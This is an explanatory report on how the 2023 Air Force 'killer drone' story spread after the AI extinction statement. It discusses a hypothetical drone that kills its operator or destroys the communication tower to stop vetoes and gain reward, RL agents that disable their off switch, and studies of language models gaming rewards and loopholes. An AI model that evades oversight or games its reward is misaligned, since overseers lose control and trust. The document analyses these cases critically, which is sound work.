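# How the Air Force "killer drone" story spread days after the 2023 AI extinction statement

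## What the colonel said and what happened that week

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI Test and Operations, told a defence conference in London that a drone in a computer simulation had killed its operator after the operator kept it from scoring points. News outlets around the world carried the story on 1 June. By the next morning the Air Force had denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton had said that he "mis-spoke".

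The drone story broke two days after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed it. Because both stories concerned machines that might turn against people, the statement may have helped the drone story spread, and perhaps keep circulating after it was denied. How likely this is depends partly on the order of events.

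| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in building the largest AI models |
| May | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google; Sam Altman testifies to the US Senate |
| 24 May | Hamilton tells the drone story in London |
| 26 May | The Royal Aeronautical Society posts its summary of the conference |
| 30 May | CAIS publishes the extinction statement |
| 31 May | Screen captures of the society's post begin to spread |
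| 1 June | News outlets report the story |
| 2 June | The Air Force's denial reaches most reports; the society adds Hamilton's retraction |

### The talk and the society's post

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for people in aerospace, held its Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) reports just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates from the armed services, industry, universities and the press. Robinson and Bridgewater edit the society's magazine, and the drone story came from their post. Hamilton spoke on the second day, according to *An AI-Powered Drone Tried to Attack Its Human Operator*, Davis's report on the news site Insider.

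Hamilton was well placed to know about such tests. *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, in The War Zone, noted that besides his AI post he commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a hub for work on drones and autonomous aircraft. The caption of an official U.S. Air Force photograph, *Col. Tucker Hamilton* (2024), lists him as a flight test pilot who had earlier directed the service's AI Accelerator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He had also worked on a system that takes over an F-16 fighter when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. But in a 2022 interview that Vice later quoted, he warned that AI was "very brittle", meaning easy to trick, and could be "our downfall" if people handled it badly.

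Robinson and Bridgewater covered his talk in three paragraphs near the end of a very long post, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the computer network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They wrote that he cautioned against relying too much on AI, which he said comes up with unexpected strategies for reaching its goal, and then they recounted his example.

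The drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, ground batteries that fire at aircraft. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes rejected a target it had correctly identified. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Robinson and Bridgewater quoted Hamilton as saying. The trainers then taught the system that it would lose points for killing the operator. It then destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton concluded that nobody can discuss AI and autonomy without talking about ethics.

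The phrase "We were training it in simulation" is in quotation marks, as Hamilton's own words. If the quotation is accurate, the idea that his side had run a simulation came from him, not from a careless paraphrase by the two editors.

Hamilton's first account described a simulation, and his second described a thought experiment. In a simulation, software runs and an AI system acts in a virtual setting. Nobody gets hurt, but the makers may find that the system does things they had not foreseen. In a thought experiment, someone sets out a situation and reasons about what would follow without running any software, so the outcome can only be as sound as the reasoning.

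The method he described is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it points, called reward, for outcomes. The system tries many actions, at first more or less at random, and adjusts itself so that the actions that scored well become more likely. An example with invented numbers shows how the story is supposed to work. Ten SAM sites are worth one point each, and the operator forbids strikes on four of them, so a drone that obeys scores six. If a drone that hears no order is free to fire, one that kills the operator first can score ten. If the trainers then deduct twenty points for killing the operator, that drone ends with minus ten, and obeying is the better choice again. But destroying the tower also silences the operator, carries no penalty, and brings the score back to ten. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking, because the system earns its points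 in a way the designers did not intend. The system can do this without malice or any understanding of what an operator is. Hamilton's account, in which the system "started realising" that the human stood in its way, makes the process sound much more like plotting.

### The extinction statement

The society published the post on Friday 26 May, but the press mostly overlooked it until the following Wednesday, according to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI*, a retrospective on a military news site. The post covered the war in Ukraine, sixth-generation fighters, satellites and late payments to small defence firms before it got to Hamilton.

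CAIS published its 22-word statement on the last of those days, Tuesday 30 May. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told him that the text was so short because a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message. People who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign it.

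The statement drew attention because of who signed it. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun of Meta, the third winner that year, did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also highlighted the signature of Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Hamilton's story involved the same method, though nobody had yet connected the list with the story.

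The extinction statement does not explain how AI might kill anyone, and some journalists looked elsewhere for an explanation. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), published by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), drew on a CAIS newsletter about Bengio's recent writing and listed four ways an AI might come to pursue harmful goals. In one, people specify the goal badly. In another, the AI develops subgoals that help it reach its target but do too much harm. The article therefore gave DW's readers the basic idea of the drone story two days before that story broke. But DW is only one outlet, and it is not known how many of its readers later shared Hamilton's story.

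The extinction statement was widely covered. *AISN #28*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter reviewing the organisation's year, lists coverage on the front page of the New York Times and in the Guardian, BBC News, Reuters, the Washington Post, CNN, the Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal and other outlets. The list is the organisation's own and gives no audience figures, but it shows that newsrooms on both sides of the Atlantic had covered a story about AI and human extinction that week. The Guardian and the BBC soon covered the drone story as well.

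Those desks had been covering AI warnings since the spring. In March the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk, but few people from the leading laboratories did. In May Hinton left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The same month, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI goes wrong "it can go quite wrong", and asked for regulation. Roose also reported that, a week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the news of the time helped the drone story spread, these two months of alarm may have contributed as much as the 22-word statement of 30 May.

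Hamilton spoke six days before CAIS published the statement, and Robinson and Bridgewater published their account, including its Skynet heading, four days before. The statement therefore cannot have influenced what he said or how they presented it. It can have affected only how people received the story from 30 May onwards. The earlier warnings came before the talk and could in principle have influenced it. The two editors wrote that AI was a major theme of the summit "as might be expected", and mentioned ChatGPT. But Hamilton had been making similar remarks in 2022, so he hardly needed the events of that spring to prompt him.

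### How the story spread

On 31 May, the day after the statement, social media accounts began posting screen captures of Hamilton's three paragraphs. Sandboxx found that many of the people who posted them omitted or had missed that the killing was supposed to have happened in a simulation. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) likewise traces the surge to snippets of the post on Twitter. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), a British fact-check, recorded one tweet that users shared hundreds of times. The tweet told the story in five short sentences without the word "simulation", which appeared only in the attached screenshot.

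Some of this early spread bypassed the press. On the discussion site MetaFilter, the user They sucked his brains out! (2023) opened a thread titled *Wild stuff from this year's Royal Aeronautical Future Combat meeting* at 1:57 p.m. on 1 June by the site's clock. Commenters had evidently gone to the society's post itself, because they quoted unrelated passages from it about drones in Ukraine and fighter cockpits. The story first reminded them of fiction, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, a short story by Peter Watts and the *Terminator* films. Doubts about the simulation appeared within the hour. At 3:16 p.m. one commenter complained of having hurried to write an explanation of the story because it was "spreading so fast". The same person later objected that the AI industry was directing attention to a future existential threat while people were already mishandling quite simple systems.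 This is slight evidence that readers had the larger debate in mind, although this commenter used it to play the drone story down. The programmer Willison (2023) put an extract from the society's post on his blog the same day.

News sites then covered the story. Motherboard, Vice's technology section, had published its article by 21:48 UTC on 1 June, late evening in Britain. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), a record from Twitter's system of reader-written notes, shows that at that minute a user marked as helpful a note citing the Vice article to assure people that nobody had died. Slashdot, a technology news forum, reposted the opening of Vice's article as *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test*, which drew 212 comments.

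Insider, Fox News, The War Zone and The Guardian (2023) ran their own versions of the story, and The Irish Times (2023) reprinted The Guardian's on 2 June. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact-check, examined an Instagram clip from the same day in which a speaker, whom the post identified as the YouTuber Philip DeFranco, presented the story as fact.

The best figure for the story's reach comes from fact-checkers at the British broadcaster Channel 4, who reported that the Vice article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours of publication. That is a lot for three paragraphs from a trade conference. But the figure covers only one article, and an interaction may be just a click on a "like" button. Channel 4 also gave no figure for a comparable story from a quieter week, so the count does not show how much of the attention was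 due to that spring's AI news.

Vice logged the Air Force's denial at 12:55 a.m. on 2 June and Hamilton's retraction at 7:30 a.m. If those are New York times, the retraction came just under fourteen hours after the earliest trace of the article on Twitter. In the denial, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek told Insider that the service had not conducted "any such AI-drone simulations". Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the rogue drone was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military.

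## What the drone reports said about warnings of AI catastrophe

If the extinction statement helped the drone story spread, the news reports should show some sign of it, and some do. A few journalists mentioned the two stories together, and others connected the drone with older or more general fears about AI. But several of the earliest reports were about the drone alone.

### Reports that joined the two stories

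The clearest example is Ishveena Singh's *When bloodthirsty AI drone ‘killed’ its human operator during tests*, published on DroneDJ, a news site for drone users. Singh first wrote that the dangers of AI were "making headlines once again". She recalled that earlier in the week the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories had compared future AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. Her next sentence began "And now" and introduced the drone. Singh never claimed that the warning and the test were connected, but readers would take the drone as the next event in the same story.

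Other writers mentioned the statement only at the end. Francisco Pires closed Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* by drawing a moral from the story, remarking that there was a reason AI experts had signed a letter about "extinction risk". The Ukrainian technology site Mezha.Media, which took its account of the drone from the magazine PC Gamer, added a last paragraph about the warning and its signatories but did not explain the connection.

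In Pakistan's Express Tribune, *AI drone 'kills' human operator; US Air Force denies incident* (2023) followed the Air Force's denial with a paragraph on Altman's Senate testimony and Geoffrey Hinton. According to the newspaper, Hinton had equated the danger of extinction from AI with that of pandemics and nuclear war. The same comparison appears in the extinction statement, which Hinton had signed along with hundreds of others, but the newspaper attributed it to him alone and did not mention CAIS.

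The BBC connected the stories more loosely. In a short passage subheaded "AI warnings", *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* mentions several recent warnings from people in the industry and adds that experts disagree about how serious the risk is. It then quotes Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, who had told the BBC earlier that week that the military should not have AI powers at all. But the report was about the denial and the retraction, so this passage cannot have helped to spread the false version.

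### The link on the Guardian's page

The Guardian connected the drone story to the extinction statement with a link. A later copy of its article, by then headlined *US air force denies running simulation in which AI drone ‘killed’ operator*, has a "Read more" box just after Hamilton's account of the killing. The box leads to the newspaper's 30 May report on the statement, *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (Abdul, 2023), so a reader who had just learned that a drone "killed the operator" would next see a headline about human extinction.

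It is unclear whether the box was there on 1 June, when the story was spreading fastest. News Sniffer, a site that records changes to news articles, preserves the first three versions of The Guardian's *AI-controlled US military drone ‘kills’ its operator in simulated test* (2023), which appeared over about five hours. None of them mentions the extinction statement, and neither does a copy of an early version that someone pasted into an Italian mailing list. However, both kinds of copy may preserve only an article's paragraphs and leave out the boxes between them. The copy that does have the link carries a notice that the article is more than seven months old, so The Guardian could have added the link on the first evening or much later. It is also unclear whether an editor or software added it.

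### Reports that drew on a wider alarm

On 1 June, The War Zone placed the drone story within "a broader surge in concerns" about AI, citing the March letter calling for a pause as its example. It quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" and noted that critics thought the letter exaggerated remote worst cases. It did not mention the extinction statement, which had come out on 30 May with much more prominent signatories.

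Motherboard's article in Vice matters more than the others because so many people shared it. It too left out the extinction statement. It cited Altman's testimony that AI could "cause significant harm to the world" and mentioned two examples of harm from chatbots, including a lawyer's court filing that contained cases ChatGPT had made up. It then described the drone as a worst-case example of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

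The drone reports' main illustration of these warnings was the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. It imagines a very powerful AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a system would have reason to get rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips.

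Hamilton's story closely resembles Bostrom's, because in both a machine with a harmless or at least ordinary goal attacks whoever can stop it. Pires made the same comparison in Tom's Hardware and identified the general idea as instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different final goals may all benefit from staying switched on and removing obstacles. But Bostrom's machine is powerful enough to threaten everyone, while Hamilton's drone only had to learn that it scored more points without an operator. The comparison therefore made a story about one badly designed scoring system look like a small-scale version of a global catastrophe.

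Vice also cited a paper, co-authored by a researcher affiliated with Google DeepMind, that concluded a world-ending catastrophe was "likely" under certain conditions. One condition was an AI finding unintended strategies for reaching its goal, such as eliminating potential threats. Neither this paper nor Bostrom's thought experiment was new that week, so Motherboard's writers could have made the same comparisons when AI risk was not in the news, although Altman's testimony was only a couple of weeks old.

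BroBible's *AI Military Drone Attacks Its Human Operator*, which appeared shortly before the Air Force's denial, made one of the vaguest references to catastrophe. It addressed readers who had ever worried that AI would put "an end to humanity". The phrase may echo the extinction statement, or it may owe as much to films. Business Standard (2023), an Indian newspaper, treated the drone as one more item of AI news. It followed its account with a story unrelated to catastrophe, about Japan's privacy regulator warning OpenAI over its collection of personal data.

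### Reports that made no link

Davis, whose report for Insider was among the first and included the Air Force's denial, wrote only about war. He did not mention any open letter or any risk to humanity as a whole. He thought the story would add to worries that AI was about to bring "a bloody new chapter in warfare". For balance, he described tests that had gone better, including a 2020 competition in which an AI-operated F-16 beat a human pilot in five simulated dogfights.

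The Daily Beast's *U.S. Air Force’s AI-Controlled Drone Test Goes Wildly Off the Rails* summarized the story in one paragraph and referred readers to Vice for the rest. It was labeled "SKYNET IS COMING" but did not mention that spring's warnings. Max Hauptman, writing for a military audience in Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, joked about computers that restart to install updates at the worst moment. His subheading adapts a speech from *The Terminator* about a machine that cannot be reasoned with. DroneXL (2023) began with the simulation and went straight to Hamilton's account. Dawn (2023), a Pakistani newspaper, ended its 3 June report with the destruction of the communication tower.

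These reports are evidence against the idea that the extinction statement drove the coverage. Their writers were competing for attention, and could easily have made the drone seem more important by mentioning a warning signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. The headlines, which were most of what people saw if they shared a link without opening it, also count against the idea. Channel 4 collected those from Vice, Insider and Fox News, and all three are about a drone, an operator and a simulation.

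The DroneDJ, Express Tribune, Tom's Hardware and BBC reports all include the Air Force's denial, which suggests that most of the explicit connections appeared after the story had begun to spread. However, Pires may have added the denial to an earlier text. The surviving early versions of the reports that launched the story in the press do not mention the extinction statement.

### From the page to the reader

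Articles like Singh's show that some writers thought the two stories belonged together, but not that readers shared the drone story for that reason. Journalists routinely add recent events to a report as background, and would probably have done so even if the background had no effect on their audience. The extinction statement could also have helped the drone story spread where coverage didn't mention it. Someone who had read about extinction on Tuesday could have made the connection on Thursday without any help from Insider, and an editor could have chosen the story because AI was in the news without saying so in print.

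A few readers recorded their reactions in the comments under Pires's article in Tom's Hardware. One argued that the people developing AI had "warned over and over" and that everyone kept laughing it off. Three others thought of films, naming *Eagle Eye*, Skynet and HAL 9000, and two of the commenters recalled game-playing programs, one of which supposedly paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. The article ended with the extinction letter, but only one of these commenters focused on the developers' warnings.

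The company behind the ad blocker AdGuard described its own reaction in a blog post, *AI drone ‘killed’ human operator, or did it?*. It called the media frenzy "understandable" because Altman had just warned of extinction, and said it had not doubted the experiment until the denial came. This is a first-hand account of the effect that the amplification theory depends on. But the post is marketing written after the event, and the same passage gives Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning as a second reason.

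### Counts of AI coverage

Better evidence would be daily searches for the drone story, or a count of articles about it compared with a similar story from a calmer month, but no such figures seem to exist. Several studies measure news coverage of AI in general during 2023, which gives some idea of what readers had been seeing.

In the largest study, *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted 24,827 English-language articles by topic. The articles came from 703 outlets and were published between January 2018 and November 2023. Regulation and security made up 16% of them. Articles on that topic surged in the week of 7 May 2023, which the researchers tentatively connected with a White House meeting of technology executives on 4 May. The surge came about three weeks before the extinction statement, so the press was already covering AI's dangers heavily.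 In Britain, where Hamilton spoke, regulation and security accounted for 31% of articles, more than any other topic.

The same study suggests that the press was not in a panic. Xian and colleagues used a language model to rate the tone of each article, and it classed 66% as neutral and 28% as positive, leaving about 6% negative. The ratings are rough, because the model was about 74% accurate on a standard test made of tweets. Articles on regulation and security were more negative than the rest. The study also offers little evidence about the drone story, because the researchers searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". Vice's article could have been included because it mentions ChatGPT, but Davis's article doesn't mention it.

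A second study, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), examines the language of the coverage using frame semantics, a method that groups words by the kind of situation they bring to mind. Words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe" all suggest a situation in which something could go wrong. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the language of warning appeared in a much larger share of sentences about AI. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what the danger was. That vagueness may have made it easier for the drone story to spread, because the story included a weapon, a victim and a motive. But the study compares long periods before and after ChatGPT, so it cannot separate the effect of one week in May from that of the preceding six months.

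In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the Nexis news database on 8 June for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, and judged that the subject had become "a major talking point" by the end of May. The numbers began to rise around 2017, long before ChatGPT. She did not publish weekly totals, and her search would have missed articles that used the statement's word, "extinction", but not "existential risk". In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins analysed 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found that they portrayed AI in mixed and sometimes paradoxical ways. Their sample ends just before the press reported the drone story.

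### Other reasons for the story to spread

The story would have appealed to editors even without the other news about AI. It came from a named colonel in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, and he was describing a failure on his own side. The Daily Beast called him "a senior U.S. Air Force official" in its second sentence. Editors would have had much more reason to hesitate if the source had been anonymous or an outside critic.

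Hamilton also told the story well. Almost every outlet quoted his line "So what did it do? It killed the operator," which is short and easy to remember. The attack on the tower adds a second twist. Readers can follow and repeat the story without knowing about reinforcement learning.

Robinson and Bridgewater mentioned Skynet in their heading, so the story already included a comparison with the *Terminator* films. The War Zone embedded trailers for *The Terminator* and *WarGames* in its report, and quoted a general who had spoken in 2016 of "the Terminator Conundrum". Instagram users made the same comparison. *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical*, a Dunya News fact-check, includes a post that reads "Literally, Skynet", which was shared after the denial. The films had been shorthand for dangerous AI for years. Nerlich recalls that when Cambridge academics set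 up a centre to study existential risk in 2012, some tabloids called it a centre for "Terminator studies".

These explanations could all be true, and the extinction statement could still have had an effect, since a week of warnings might have made people readier to believe a colonel or quicker to think of Skynet. The other explanations do not easily account for the timing. The colonel's rank, the quotation and the Skynet heading were all in the society's post on 26 May, and the films were decades old, yet few people took notice until 31 May. The extinction statement appeared between those dates, which is the best argument that it made a difference. But 26 May was a Friday, and the following Monday was a public holiday in Britain and the United States. Because the passage was so far down the post, it may have taken until Wednesday for someone to find it and post a picture.

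## What experts and journalists said about why the story was believed

Several specialists in military AI thought public anxiety had helped the drone story spread. DefenseScoop, a military technology site, published their views in *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* on 14 June 2023, about two weeks after the first news reports.

### The public mood

Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, said people were very worried about generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. She thought this "high anxiety might have amplified this story in an unhelpful way". Paul Scharre, who had helped develop the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and now worked at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that a year earlier the story might have interested "a few niche communities who look at military AI", but that in June 2023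 the technology was advancing quickly and some people were afraid of it.

These comments directly support the idea that AI news amplified the story, and both people knew the subject well. But neither had measured anything, and both commented after they knew how the episode ended. Their expertise is in weapons and AI, not in how news spreads, although Scharre probably had a fair idea of how much attention such stories usually got.

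Neither of them mentioned the extinction statement in the published interviews. Scharre compared June 2023 with the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so anything that happened in AI in between could explain the change he noticed. In its own summary, DefenseScoop suggested that coverage of "broader existential threats" before the drone story may have contributed to the negative reaction. That could include the statement, but it could equally mean the March letter or Geoffrey Hinton's warnings.

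Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the site he had recently read two conflicting articles on the same day. In one, a "legend in AI" warned that AI could go rogue and threaten human existence. In the other, a software entrepreneur argued for caution but did not want to miss the benefits. Shanahan concluded that if people who had researched AI for years could not agree, its future was largely unknowable. He was talking about generative AI in general, but that disagreement would have made it harder for an ordinary reader to dismiss a colonel's story as absurd.

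A Gizmodo journalist made a similar point, writing that the episode "encapsulates the state of AI discourse today". The article described a conversation that moved between fantasy, Silicon Valley publicity and alarming real technology, with most people unsure which was which. On this view, both the week's warnings and sales talk about AI had confused people.

### Sharing, believing and distrust

People can share a story without believing it, or without being frightened by it. In *KILLER ROBOTS ON THE MARCH!!!*, a blogger at Lawyers, Guns & Money admitted retweeting the drone story as "another example of obvious stupidity relative to AI", without having worked out whether the stupidity lay in the simulation or in the reporting. One retweet is weak evidence, but the blogger's own account of why they shared the story does not mention fear of extinction.

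At least two of the specialists doubted the story, though they had heard the same months of warnings as everyone else. Scharre's first response was to ask "what actually happened?", and Shanahan thought it did not sound accurate. Both said this after the Air Force's denial, so hindsight may have shaped their accounts. Probasco's first thought was that this was why the military tests in simulation, which suggests she initially believed a simulation had taken place. She then thought the story was getting "swept into science fiction-type fears".

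Shanahan also gave an explanation that did not depend on the AI news. He said that some people do not trust the US military with AI, and that Hamilton's story confirmed their worst fears. When they heard that it had not happened, they answered that it could have. The distrust predated Hamilton's story. Google employees had protested against their company's part in Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and which uses machine learning to pick out people and objects in surveillance footage.

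The Gizmodo article is an example of the reaction Shanahan described. Its writer called it "frighteningly possible" that the test had taken place and the government was now hiding it, but conceded that there was no evidence for this. Someone who already thought that way would have found the story believable whenever it came out.

### A scoring system that rewards killing the operator

People who knew about reinforcement learning would also recognise the story's technical logic. Suppose, as an illustration, ten SAM sites are worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes strikes on three of them. The table gives the drone's score under different rules.

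| What the drone does | Fires unless told "no" | Fires unless told "no", and loses 50 points for killing the operator | Fires only when told "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator first | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower first | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The three protected sites are together worth 30 points, so a penalty for killing the operator changes what the drone learns only if it exceeds 30. Even then, the drone still gains points by attacking the tower. So far, the arithmetic supports Hamilton's account.

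If the drone needs a "yes" before it can fire, it gains no points by killing the operator or destroying the communication tower, because it can no longer receive approval. Hamilton's account suggests such a rule. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave the "final go/no go", and Hamilton described an operator who would say "yes, kill that threat". The War Zone raised the problem in its report, asking whether a system that was supposed to need human input before a strike had been allowed to rewrite its own rules during the mission.

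For the story to be true, the drone must also be able to attack its own side. The War Zone asked why the designers would only deduct points for such attacks instead of making them impossible, for instance by geofencing, which uses software to keep an aircraft out of a marked area. In a simulation, somebody would also have to program the operator and the tower as objects the drone can destroy, and make the vetoes stop when it does. A team that had programmed all this would probably have suspected that the drone might learn to attack the operator or the tower.

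Even then, the drone has to learn during training that killing the operator increases its reward. If it can aim at 1,000 places and fires ten random shots in each practice run, it will hit the operator in about one run in a hundred. That is often enough to learn from if the computer repeats the exercise many thousands of times. If the operator is out of range, the drone will never learn that killing the operator is rewarded.

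The training method also matters. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that some methods produce systems that ignore a supervisor's interventions, while others produce systems that learn to avoid them. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a small grid, where a supervisor might stop it unless it first disabled its off switch. Two of the four training methods they tested led the agent to disable the switch. The simulation had no weapons, but these agents removed the means of stopping them because doing so increased their reward, as Hamilton's drone does when it destroys the tower.

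More recent drone research has found a less dramatic problem with human overrides. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone flying to a destination through moving traffic while a pilot or safety system sometimes took over the steering. After the drone regained control, it was more likely to collide with other aircraft. The interruption seems to have disturbed its memory of what was around it, and a redesigned memory cut these collisions by 74%. The experiment shows that a human override can cause problems even when the machine doesn't resist it, but this drone could only steer, so the results can't show what an armed one would learn.

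### Real cases of specification gaming

Scharre told DefenseScoop that reinforcement learning often produces surprises, but that the system rarely reaches some higher understanding and turns on its controller. More often, it takes its instructions literally or finds a loophole in its rewards. His favourite example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell so that it would never lose. The program best known for this searched ahead through possible button presses and did not use reinforcement learning. Scharre may therefore have misdescribed the method, though pausing was still a way to avoid losing without playing well.

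OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case that does involve reinforcement learning. The company trained a system to play CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the system scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Dario Amodei, who later signed the extinction statement, co-wrote the account.

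For both the boat and the drone, the points do not measure what the designers wanted. But the boat only collected points wherever it could find them, while the drone has to spend time on a target that earns nothing in order to score more later. Reinforcement learning can produce this behavior, as the agents that disabled their off switch show, but it is harder to learn than driving in circles.

Newer AI systems game their instructions too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave leading language models eight tasks with loopholes, such as a sales job in which a model could meet its quota by recording an invalid sale. Every model exploited the loopholes at least some of the time in most of the tasks, and further training by reinforcement learning raised the rate by 32% to 170% in four pairs of models. Telling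 the models not to use a particular exploit helped but did not end the problem. The researchers add that in real use nobody would know all the possible exploits in advance. The trainers in Hamilton's story have the same difficulty when they forbid an attack on the operator but don't think to forbid one on the tower.

These results do not predict what a given system will do. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models through a simplified boat race without telling them the aim. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single square to collect points, while a version of the Chinese model Qwen3 completed laps. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models exploited loopholes in anywhere from 0% of attempts (two Claude models) to 13.9% (a DeepSeek model). *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a test built from 21 text games, found that a model's tendency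 to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. The boat example is therefore weak evidence about how a drone would behave, though it makes the drone story easier to believe.

Knowledge of military tactics could also make the story believable. Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, a newsletter article written as the story spread, found the attack on the tower consistent with how air forces operate. Air forces disrupt an enemy's signals before bombing its air defences, and the drone in Hamilton's story did something similar to its own side. The writer thought the move seemed creative at first and then obvious.

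Knowing about the Tetris and boat cases might have led someone to believe the story even without the extinction statement. But both cases had been public for years by June 2023, so they don't explain why the story spread when it did. Most people who saw it on Instagram or Twitter had probably never heard of the boat race, and they would have had to rely more on the colonel's rank and on what they had recently read about AI.

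### Whether it could have happened

Hamilton withdrew his claim that the simulation had taken place, but told the Royal Aeronautical Society that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the result he had described was a "plausible outcome". Shanahan disagreed. "I don't think it could have happened the way it was described," he told DefenseScoop. He had first assumed that Hamilton was describing a group discussion around a table, a common exercise in the military.

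Shanahan's argument was mainly about procedure. He said that the review required by Pentagon directive 3000.09, which governs how officials develop, test and field autonomous weapons, would have caught anything like Hamilton's drone. He may well be right about a weapon being readied for combat. But testers run simulations partly to find such failures, so a simulated drone that attacked its operator would not mean that the safeguards had failed. A review process also can't determine what a badly rewarded system would learn in training, which was what Hamilton was talking about.

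Hamilton has the better case on that narrower question. A simulated drone could learn to attack its operator if designers let it fire without approval, allowed it to target its own side and trained it by a suitable method. But a plausible outcome isn't necessarily a likely one, and the society's update attributed both "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes" to Hamilton's thought experiment. Designers could prevent this particular attack by requiring a "yes" before each strike. The operator in Hamilton's story seems to have been giving that approval, which is a good reason to agree with Shanahan about the version Hamilton told in London.

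Scharre had doubted the report, but he called it a good thought experiment because AI systems sometimes behave in surprising ways and the military ought to anticipate them. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who had helped revise the directive, also defended the exercise. In an emailed statement, he called it an example of the department working through "hypothetical safety issues now, even before a simulation". Horowitz had an obvious interest in presenting it that way, but he still treated the scenario as something worth guarding against.

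Later in 2023 Stratton and Kehrt, reporting for the military news site The War Horse, pointed out that Hamilton's correction had not ruled the scenario out. They quoted Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies ethics and new technology at the research organisation RAND, warning that an AI system working in conditions it was not trained for "might do completely unintended things in ways that could be harmful". A reader could therefore accept that no drone had attacked anyone, even in a simulation, and still share Hamilton's worry that one might.

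## How the denial and the correction were reported

By the end of 2 June, several outlets had rewritten the drone stories they had published the day before. Vice listed its changes at the foot of its article, with the time of each.

### The changes to Vice's article

Vice's first headline was "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". In the opening sentence, which the forum Slashdot copied, Vice wrote that Hamilton had "revealed" the killing at a conference. The word "revealed" presented his claim as fact.

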